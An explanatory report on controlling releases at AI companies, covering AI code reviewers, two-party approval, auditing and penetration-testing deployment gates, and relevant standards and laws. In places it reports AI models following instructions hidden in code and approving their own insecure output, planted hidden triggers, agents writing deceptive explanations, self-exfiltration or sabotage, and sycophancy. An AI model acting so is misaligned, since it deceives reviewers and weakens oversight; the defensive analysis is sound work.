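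The combined score of 82.1% is probably optimistic, because it was calculated as if people would review as carefully with an AI reviewer's comments as without them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

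AI reviewers did much worse on private code than on open-source projects. On 800 changes from two large repositories at one company, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so the reviewer more often needed to know how the rest of the system worked. An AI company's private code may well pose the same difficulty.

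Older models did worse still in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). On 174 changes from open-source Python projects, the best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, caught about a third of the known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged this tool by whether its comments seemed sensible would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not decide which changes to merge.

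### How AI reviewers miss bugs

In the study by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only about 8% of their steps involved running code.

The models also sometimes accepted incorrect code too readily. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition didn't do what a code comment and the author's description both said it should, but every model accepted it as correct. In another case, Opus 5 assumed a faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

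This weakness matters more when an agent is the author, because agents can write fluent explanations of code that doesn't work. A malicious author can do so deliberately. The studies tested AI reviewers on accidental bugs, so their scores may overstate how well the reviewers catch code designed to deceive them. A company can require the reviewer to run the changed code and test the author's claims, instead of only reading them.

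Large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of files were harder to review. Reviewers' odds of catching a bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. A company can limit the size of an agent's proposals and require it to submit unrelated edits separately.

Human and AI reviewers tend to find different problems, which is a good reason to use both. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also found that AI reviewers often focused on different aspects of a change than human reviewers did.

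### Two copies of one model are not two parties

A company might have one copy of Claude write a change and a second copy approve it. The copies have separate service identities, so the gate's records would show two parties. But they have the same weights, so they share many weaknesses.

The problem is worst when a model reviews code in the same conversation where it wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge the same work both in a new conversation and as the model's own earlier output. The models tended to rate the work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own output. In one test, the models had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code they were editing, and they were then five times as likely to approve the resulting insecure code.

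The bias also made the reviews less accurate. A model that compared a working fix with a broken one in a new conversation rated the working fix higher 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model judged each fix in the same response where it wrote the fix. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect, so starting the review in a new conversation helps much more than hiding the author's name.

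A new conversation can't remove blind spots that come from the model's training. Using a model from another developer may help, but probably less than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves.

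Direct tests on code and documents give mixed results. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence.

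Yang and colleagues found no benefit from using different models to review the same code change. They combined three reviews of each change into one list of comments. Three reviews by one OpenAI model caught 60.8% of the bugs, and three reviews by different models, including one from Anthropic, caught 59.8%. A single review by the OpenAI model caught 57.3%, at less than a third of the cost.

For ordinary bugs, then, a company may gain more from choosing a better reviewer than from adding a different one. Sabotage is different because it can make several copies of a model fail together, like a flaw that lets an attacker into both an author's laptop and her approver's. If an attacker has planted a hidden trigger in a model, every copy has it. A malicious instruction hidden in a file can also mislead both the copy that edits the file and the copy that reviews it. Adding more copies does little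 to reduce these risks.

A company should never count two copies of one model as two parties. A model from another developer is a better check, but some attacks will fool both models. Neither model can be held responsible for its decision in the way an employee can.

### Deciding what people still need to read

AI reviewers are most useful when they can block changes but can't approve important ones. A person can review and overturn a mistaken block, but a mistaken approval lets a bug be released if nobody else reads the change.

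Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports merging without human review only for narrow changes with little potential for harm. Such changes fit the low tier, where Meta already lets its automatic system approve some code. For medium-tier changes, an AI reviewer can show the human approver where to look. For high-tier changes, approvers should write down their own concerns before they read the AI's comments, so the comments don't steer their attention toward minor problems.

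Before relying on an AI reviewer, a company should test it on past bugs in its own code, because scores on public code can be misleading. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed up to 8.9% of the cases that an older model had got right.

Dividing the work this way also makes the volume manageable. If only a twentieth of the new code needs a person's approval, the colleague's 15 hours of reading a day drop to 45 minutes.

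## Checking whether the gates work

A company that asks people to read even a twentieth of its new code assumes that their approval stops some bad releases. Most of the evidence on this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program at Google Cloud whose surveys of software teams go back to 2014. The results are strong evidence against one common form of approval, but people often cite them as evidence against every form.

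### Approval boards and failure rates

Many companies send significant changes to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the change. The 2014 State of DevOps survey of more than 9,200 people compared these boards with peer review, in which a colleague approves the change. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report Is Here* (2014), a post by one of the survey's authors, reports that outside approval significantly affected the pace of delivery "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". Microsoft's *Happy, Happier, DevOps* lists peer-reviewed approval among the survey's five predictors of high performance. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a later analysis of the 2014–2017 surveys that found no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that fail.

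DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* examined the question again in a survey of almost 1,000 people. The researchers sorted teams into four groups by how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how fast they recovered from failures, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. Teams in that group typically reported that 46–60% of their changes failed, compared with 0–15% in the other three.

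DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. The data supported an explanation for why formal approval might cause more failures, which is that it takes so long that teams save up their changes and release them in large, risky batches. One sentence in the report implies that heavy approval was associated with lower failure rates, but it contradicts the rest of the page and is probably a mistake.

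DORA's 2019 report recommends that no individual control a process from end to end and that a teammate approve each change during code review. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends more scrutiny for high-risk changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board had no correlation with better availability or fewer failures, but that effective change management in general was strongly correlated with better availability.

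DORA's latest survey, in 2025, had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), people who relied more on AI reported faster delivery but less stable releases. About 38% of respondents said that more than 16% of their changes failed. A year earlier, heavier AI use was associated with both slower delivery and instability, so teams seem to have fixed the slow delivery but not the instability. DORA acknowledges that it can't explain why from its survey.

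DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide for managers rather than a new survey, calls checking AI-written code a "verification tax" and warns that change approval must scale with the volume of code. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* uses the company's own customer data and associates AI use with a 441% rise in the median time that changes spend in review. Faros sells tools for making such measurements, so its figure deserves some caution.

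### What the surveys can't detect

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether approval boards cause failures or are set up because of them. DORA observes that organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. The 2019 sample was also far from random, because DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Only about 12% of respondents, roughly 120 people, were in the lowest group. The link between change approval and performance was one of the weaker ones in DORA's statistical model, significant at the 5% level when most others reached 0.1%.

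Even a perfect survey of failure rates would not reveal whether an approval rule prevents the rare, catastrophic failures that matter most to an AI company. Suppose 1,001 of a company's 10,000 changes in a year fail, one of them catastrophically. If the rule prevented only the catastrophe, the failure rate would drop from 10.01% to 10%. Respondents to DORA's 2019 survey chose from bands such as 0–15%, so the company's answer would be the same with or without the rule.

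Malicious changes are even harder to see in this data. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and somebody has to repair it. A well-made backdoor leaves the service running normally, so the change that adds it counts as a success. The surveys also can't be used to count employees who considered stealing the weights but gave up because a colleague would have had to approve the access.

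The surveys support reserving human approval for the changes that need it and choosing approvers who understand the work. But they offer almost no guidance on whether new model weights need two approvers.

### What human reviewers catch

Reviewers often miss security holes they are capable of finding. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarizes an experiment in which several developers overlooked a common, easily detected vulnerability. Many of them found it once the researchers told them the code contained one.

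Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether security instructions and checklists help reviewers find vulnerabilities. They gave 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, a code change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that exposed sensitive information and a weak encryption method. Some participants received no special instructions, some were asked to look for security problems, and the rest were asked to do the same with a checklist. Asking people to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection, even when the researchers had written it for that change.

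A company can apply this result with little effort by putting a specific question at the top of each high-tier request, such as "Could this change let anyone reach the weights without a second approval?" But each person in the experiment did only one review, and people may stop noticing a question they see every day.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. These numbers don't give a catch rate, because the researchers collected the two groups separately, but they do show how the groups differed:

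| More common when reviewers caught the defect | More common when they missed it |
|---|---|
| The review took longer | The change touched more directories |
| The author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's code | The reviewer had done more reviews overall |
| The change was a bug fix | The file had a longer history of edits |

The result for experienced reviewers surprised the researchers. Perhaps the people who review the most are also the most rushed, or get the hardest changes. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that its busiest reviewer is its safest. It can limit how many high-tier requests one person handles in a day, and ask authors to split changes that span many parts of the system.

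Reviewers did best on flaws they could spot by reading a few lines, such as a miscalculated buffer size. They more often missed flaws in how a program checks its input or manages logins. Finding those requires looking at more of the system or running a test. Login code helps protect a deployment gate, so changes to it need both a reviewer and tests that try to break in.

### When approval becomes a formality

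The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, examined records of more than a million technology changes from 2019. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* reports that approval boards accepted over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected none that year.

About 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. At that rate, a board that approved 1,000 major changes without a refusal would have let through about 38 that led to incidents. The boards may still have helped, because major changes are more complex and people may fix a proposal's worst problems when they know a board will see it. But the FCA suspected that many boards were acting as "flight control", coordinating when changes happened instead of judging whether they should happen. In the same records, firms that made smaller, more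 frequent releases had fewer failures, which supports DORA's point about batch size.

Approvers become careless partly because they rarely see anything bad. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and an approver handles 200 a month, she will see her first harmful request after about five months. Until then, approving everything unread gives the same results as careful reading and takes much less time.

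A company can plant mistakes to find out whether its approvers read what they approve. A tester submits a realistic change with a harmless but clear defect, such as a test result for the wrong version of the model, and the gate is set to discard the change whatever the approver decides. Approvers should know that such tests happen, though not when. If they catch only three of ten planted defects, the company should first check whether they have too many requests or too little information. Punishing approvers for the defects they miss would encourage them to reject anything unfamiliar.

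### Comparing what is running with what was approved

An audit should start on the production servers, because a release that skipped approval won't appear in the approval records. The auditor collects the digest of every program, weights file and adapter in use, along with the live filter settings and the complete system prompt. She compares them with the versions the registry lists as approved, and checks that each approval came from people entitled to give it. DORA recommends keeping a record of every production change with its authors and its authenticated approvals, which makes the last step much easier.

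Suppose she checks 400 servers for the chatbot. Everything matches on 394 of them. Five are running a model the company withdrew last month, probably because the rollback missed them. One has a program whose digest was never in the registry. The security team should treat that server as a possible break-in until someone can explain it, even though 99.75% of the servers have files that somebody once approved.

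Software can make this comparison every day. Someone who doesn't administer the gate should repeat it by hand a few times a year, using logs that the administrators can't edit, in case the daily check has stopped working.

### Listing everyone who could deploy alone

The official list of approvers is a poor guide to who can release something. For each account, human or automated, the auditor should ask whether a thief who stole it tonight could change what users receive without anyone else's help. Besides gate administrators and engineers with bypass rights, the answer may be yes for:

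- a backup program that can overwrite the folder of approved weights
- a cloud administrator who can grant herself any role
- a help-desk employee who can reset two people's logins
- an old pipeline token that nobody has revoked

She should then compare the list with personnel records. People tend to collect permissions as they move between teams, because each new manager asks for the access they need and nobody asks to remove their old access. An engineer who wrote model code last year and approves releases this year may still be able to do both. Every month, the company should give its leadership a count of the accounts that can deploy alone, with a named owner and a reason for each. If the count keeps rising, the gate is getting weaker, even if nobody has changed its settings.

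### What a 98% compliance rate hides

Suppose the company makes 1,000 deployments in a month and 20 of them use the emergency bypass. Its dashboard reports 98% compliance. If all 20 were small repairs during one bad night, and an engineer reviewed each the next morning, the company has little to worry about. But the same 20 could also look like this:

| Tier | Deployments | Bypasses | Share that passed the normal gate |
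|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 10 | 60% |
| Medium | 175 | 6 | 97% |
| Low | 800 | 4 | 99.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

Here, people skipped approval for 20 of the changes that could do the most harm, or 40% of them, and the problem was hard to see among 800 routine changes. The auditor should therefore read all 20 cases. The bypass log shows who released what, but she also needs to find out whether there was a real outage at the time and whether the program is still running. If one engineer accounts for 15 of the cases, the auditor should find out why.

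The 98% also covers only deployments that the system recorded. A file copied straight onto a server appears in neither the 1,000 nor the 20, which is another reason to begin with the servers.

Emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total in the FCA's data, but almost 20% at some firms. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than for other changes. But if a company handles a fifth of its changes as emergencies, its fastest route is in routine use, and an attacker who uses it will attract little attention. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies too.

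Standing exceptions, which free a team or system from a rule until further notice, build up more quietly. Once the numbers settle, a company will have about

N = a × L

exceptions in force, where a is the number it grants each month and L is how many months the average one lasts. Granting five a month that last two years leads to 120. If each expires after a month unless someone justifies it again, and few people do, the number stays close to five. An expiry date therefore does more than a stricter application form, which might cut the new exceptions from five a month to four.

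### Signs in the approval records

The auditor should measure how long approvers spend on each request after opening it, separately from how long the request waits in a queue. A company should want requests to be opened soon and read without hurry. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, and LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), based on 8.1 million proposed changes, rates teams as "elite" if approval takes under 10 hours. Neither figure distinguishes a prompt, careful reviewer from one who clicks "approve" without looking.

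Auditors can use the time between opening and approving a change to choose which approvals to examine. An approver who accepts a 600-line change 40 seconds after opening it, for example, would have had to read 15 lines a second. The auditor can ask her what the change did and why she thought it was safe. Requiring a minimum reading time wouldn't help much, because people would open the request and do something else until the time had passed.

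| Sign | What may have gone wrong | Possible innocent reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval within seconds of opening a long change | Nobody read it | The approver had helped write an earlier draft | Whether she can explain the change, and whether she counts as an author |
| Two people approve nearly all of each other's changes | They trade approvals | Only they know that system | A third person's review of a sample |
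| An exception that people keep renewing | The rule no longer applies to that team | The gate can't handle the team's system | Whether anyone is fixing the gate |
| Someone can still approve for a team she left in spring | Nobody removes old permissions | She is finishing a handover | Personnel records for everyone who moved |
| An approver who has refused nothing in a year | Approval is a formality | Authors fix problems before they ask | Her results on planted mistakes |
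| Bypasses on the day before launches | People use the bypass to meet deadlines | Launch work caused real outages | Outage records for the same hours |

Breaking up every pair of developers who often review each other's code could make reviews worse. In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect when they had this history with the author, presumably because they knew the author's code well. For high-tier changes, a company can keep the familiar reviewer and choose the second approver from a rota.

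### Trying to get past the gate

Records show only how people have used the gate. To learn what it would stop, a company has to send it things it should reject. The tester needs written permission, a way to halt the test, and a harmless artifact. For a program, the artifact can be a few lines of code that write one message to a log and exit. For a model, it can be a copy of the approved files with an unused text file added, which changes the digest of the manifest but not the model's behavior.

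| What the tester submits | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| A program built on a laptop | It has no provenance from the official build system |
| A program with valid provenance from somebody else's project | The policy names the company's own repository |
| The approved program with an unreviewed setting | The gate checks settings as well as code |
| The approved weights with an unapproved adapter | The approval covers only a specific combination |
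| A signed model that the company has withdrawn | The server accepts only versions on the current list |
| A change that its author approves from a second account | Each account belongs to a named person |

The tester should try each of these through every route into production, including neglected ones such as a small regional cluster or the service that employees use internally. She should also submit an approved artifact through each route. If the gate rejects that too, a fault may be making it block everything, and the other rejections are little evidence that it works. She should also check the logged reason for each rejection, because a request can fail for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelled server name, without testing the gate.

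The people who respond to alerts shouldn't know about the test in advance. A blocked attempt that nobody investigates is only a partial success, because a real attacker could keep trying.

Suppose the tester makes 60 attempts and none gets through. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

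p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the test can't rule out a success rate of nearly 5%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest success rate the test can't rule out. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 attempts without a success. An attacker with a 5% chance on each attempt would have about an even chance of getting in within 14 attempts if no one responded.

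This calculation works only if the 60 attempts are independent and representative of the ways an unapproved release might reach production. Sending the same unsigned program to the same server 60 times is closer to one test than to 60. Attackers also don't choose their routes at random. If a company has 60 routes into production and one is open, a random attempt succeeds less than 2% of the time, but someone who knows about the open route succeeds every time. A company with a limited testing budget should therefore look for untested routes before repeating tests on familiar ones. When an attempt gets through, the company should close that route, search the logs for anyone who used it earlier, and rerun the whole set of tests.

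### Rehearsing a rollback

A gate will sometimes let a bad release through, so the audit should also test how quickly the company can reverse one. In DORA's 2025 survey, 43% of respondents said recovering from a failed change generally took a day or more. Only 40% of respondents to its 2019 survey tested disaster recovery on production infrastructure at least once a year. Firms told the FCA that well-tested rollback plans were important for limiting harm to customers.

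On an ordinary weekday, the company can move a small share of the chatbot's users to the previous approved model and time each step, from the decision until the last server switches. An on-call engineer should run the exercise from the written instructions, without help from whoever wrote them. Afterwards, the auditor checks the digests on the servers, confirms that the old model still works with the current filters and tools, and restarts one server to see which version it loads.

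The rehearsal may show that the gate causes delay, for example because the previous model's approval has expired or the only person who can restore it is on holiday. The company can fix such problems easily after a drill. DORA found that organizations that acted on the lessons of their recovery exercises were 1.4 times as likely to be among the top performers, though this may be because well-run organizations are better at following up.

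## What standards and laws require

Companies that test their release gates and rehearse rollbacks mostly do so by choice. None of the main American or European rules for AI developers expressly requires a second person to approve a change to a live model. The closest rule is optional and appears in a catalogue written for government computers.

### NIST's controls on changing a system

That catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must choose controls from it for their own systems. Private companies can ignore it unless a contract says otherwise, as contracts to supply cloud services to the government often do. These controls bear most directly on deployment:

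| Control | What the organization does |
|---|---|
| CM-3 | Decides which types of change need approval, reviews each one and keeps records |
| CM-3(1) | Uses software to block a change until the approvals arrive |
| CM-5 | Restricts who can make changes |
| CM-5(4) | Requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change |
| CM-5(5) | Limits who can change production, and reviews those permissions regularly |
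| CM-14 | Refuses to install software without a recognized signature |

NIST's control CM-5(4), "dual authorization", requires two people to authorize a change. Both must be able to tell whether it correctly implements what the organization approved, and both are accountable for the change. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

The wording leaves a blank for the organization to name the components that need dual authorization. An AI company could name its production weights, complete system prompt, safety filters and list of approvers, or it could name only one backup server and still report that it has the control.

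Dual authorization is optional even for the government's most sensitive unclassified systems. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* gives starting lists of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Separation of duties is on the moderate and high lists, but dual authorization for access is on none of them. Open Security Architecture, a site that catalogues the controls, doesn't show dual authorization for system changes (CM-5(4)) on any list either.

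NIST lets small organizations replace separation of duties with more frequent audits, training or stronger vetting of staff. That helps a company with three engineers, but vetting doesn't stop someone from using a stolen account, and an audit may find a bad release only after users have it.

### NIST's advice for AI developers

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) is purely advisory and adds AI-specific recommendations to NIST's general framework for secure software development. It recommends that developers protect weights, pipelines and reward models as they protect source code, and give people as little direct access to them as possible. It also recommends protecting weights and configuration parameters from unauthorized modification as well as unauthorized access. For weights, it lists multi-party authorization,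 along with encryption, digests and signatures, among the extra measures a company might add in proportion to the risk.

This is the best match for the inventory of changes an AI company needs, because it also covers training. But the phrase "in proportion to the risk" lets the company decide whether it needs a second approver.

In December 2025 NIST released a draft of version 1.2 of the general framework, which adds a practice on making software updates robust and reliable. NIST planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but in May its website still listed version 1.1 as final. Under the draft, suppliers would test updates, deliver them responsibly and preferably let customers control when to install them. Customer control is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its users get whatever version the company is serving, although some AI companies let software developers stay on a specific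 dated version for a while.

### RAND's security levels

AI companies often measure their security against a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research institute. It is also advisory. Each of its five levels describes the attackers that a company should be able to keep away from its weights:

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
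| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

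RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at the third level, SL3. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security commitments, so it isn't claiming to meet all of SL3. RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access to model weights, keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and running a program to detect insider threats.

Under this scheme, a second person's approval is a way to stop one employee from copying the weights. The scale was not designed to measure how hard it is to replace the weights or rewrite a system prompt. But a separate RAND guide recommends regularly verifying the integrity of weights, which would expose a swapped file.

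### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and the machines that hold them. The European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, spells out what "adequate" might mean. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Signatories name the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and then adopt measures such as these or others that achieve the same objectives:

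- a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights
- access only for the people and software that need it, with an audit at least every six months
- a security review of any software that can reach the weights
- background checks on staff who could read or alter the weights
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

The code's section on insiders also covers models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. But none of the measures above expressly requires a second person's approval, so a vetted engineer with write access could replace the weights alone without violating any of them.

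California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses one extensively internally. Each violation can cost the company up to $1 million.

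SB 53 sets the subjects a company's framework must cover and lets each company write its own rules. If a company publishes a promise that two people will approve every change to production weights, California can enforce that promise. A company that promises only "appropriate access controls" takes on much less risk, so lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so the choice will matter beyond California.

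### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

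The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Microsoft and Amazon, which run other companies' models in their data centers, did not sign.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration met the companies (with xAI now listed under SpaceX). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

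| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The first board meetings could easily take place before anyone outside the companies has tested the controls, so meeting all five deadlines would show very little about whether the controls work. Hiring auditors early does have an advantage, because they can object to a weak standard before a company adopts it.

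The accord also doesn't cover who may change a model. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which is about monitoring what models can do and making sure they don't break into systems. The January standards could address this in one sentence, for example by requiring that no person or AI agent can alter a production model alone.

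A separate executive order from June lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, according to Newsday (2026). Developers take part voluntarily. The order covers the model that the company submits, so the examination can't account for later changes, such as an edited prompt.

### Strong on theft, weak on tampering

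xAI's failure in May 2025, when someone changed Grok's system prompt in the middle of the night, is a useful test of these rules. Most of them would have had little bearing on it, even if they had all been in force and xAI had followed every one.

| Rule | Status for an AI company | Copying the weights | Altering the weights | Altering the prompt or filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Covered | Covered, if the company lists them | Covered, if the company lists them |
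| NIST SP 800-218A | Advisory | Covered | Covered | Partly, as configuration |
| RAND's levels | Advisory | The main subject | Indirectly | Barely |
| EU code | Voluntary, under a binding law | Detailed measures | Some measures | Barely |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The company describes its protections | The company describes its protections | Not mentioned |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

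Companies' own policies also focus more on who can access a model than on who may change it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 developers. Eleven covered the security of model weights, which METR defines as preventing unauthorized access to them. Control over who may change a model is not among the nine elements that METR found the policies tend to share.

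Putting theft first is reasonable because a company can't take back stolen weights but can restore a prompt in minutes. However, protections against theft don't prevent unauthorized changes. Encryption and limits on copying would not have slowed down an xAI employee who could already edit the prompt. AI policymakers seem to have repeated the mistake that Clark and Wilson criticized in 1987, of putting confidentiality ahead of integrity.

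Incident reporting has a similar gap. Under SB 53, unauthorized modification of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an insider swapped in an unsafe model and a colleague caught it before anyone was hurt, the company would not have to report the swap under that provision. Regulators would not learn of near misses that could help them identify which controls are failing.

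### Independent validation in banks

Banks have had to think about these controls for longer, because a faulty model can lead them to make thousands of bad loans. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It was not law, but the agencies' examiners used it when they inspected banks, so banks had good reason to follow it.

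The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model and can get it changed. Validators were generally to be people who had not built the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. Banks were to validate new models and material changes, and to review each model at least once a year. The regulators also wanted controls on the model's code so that only approved people could alter it and every change was recorded.

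An AI company could adopt the same emphasis on validators' influence. A validator who can only write a memo has little influence when a launch is days away, so she should be able to restrict how the company uses the model until someone fixes any problems she finds.

The testing that banks do is harder to apply to chatbots. A bank can compare its predictions with which borrowers defaulted, but a chatbot has no single outcome to check. A chatbot may also change every week, while a full validation can take months.

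### Approving a class of changes once

Manufacturers of medical AI want to retrain their software as they collect data, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. It must stay within the limits of the approval, but the FDA's guidance on writing a plan is advisory.

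A plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible tumors on lung scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version finds at least 90% of the tumors in a test set that the developers can't see. The manufacturer couldn't use this plan to release a version that finds only 89%, or one that also looks for broken ribs, however well it performs.

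For a chatbot, this would avoid asking two approvers to read every small edit to the system prompt. They could approve a plan like this one instead:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Changes it covers | Edits to the prompt's section on opening hours and prices |
| Changes it excludes | Anything that affects safety rules, tools or political topics |
| Check on each edit | One reviewer, then the standard behavior tests |
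| Rollout | 1% of users for a day, with automatic rollback |
| Expiry | After 20 edits or three months |

The gate must check whether an edit belongs to the class. Software can check that an edit stays within one section, but not that it is "minor". Each edit still needs a reviewer, because a prompt is just text and someone could write a new safety instruction in the section on opening hours.

The tests should compare each version with the one the approvers originally saw. If every version may score one point lower than the last, ten permitted updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule. The company should also count failed attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

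1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A plan suits new model weights poorly because retraining a chatbot can change its behavior on any subject, whereas the lung program has one job that the FDA can measure. OpenAI found this when several training changes that seemed helpful made GPT-4o sycophantic. A plan is also a standing permission that a thief can use, so approving or widening one should count as a high-tier change.

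### Who designs the controls and who checks them

One argument for letting companies design their own controls is that, as National Law Review notes, AI companies understand their systems better than regulators do, and detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete. If a 2024 rule had required a person to read every line of new code, it might have sounded reasonable then, but a company like Anthropic, whose AI now writes far more code than its staff could read, would have had to break the rule or stop most of its work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early can lock in policies that don't work, but also that waiting leaves the public exposed.

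None of this justifies letting the company assess its own release controls. Its executives want to launch on time, and outsiders can't see the approval process. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the caveats that Anthropic redacts from its risk reports without revealing them to attackers.

The auditor's independence is the weak point. The accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what auditors test, or whether anyone publishes the results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies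 they assess.

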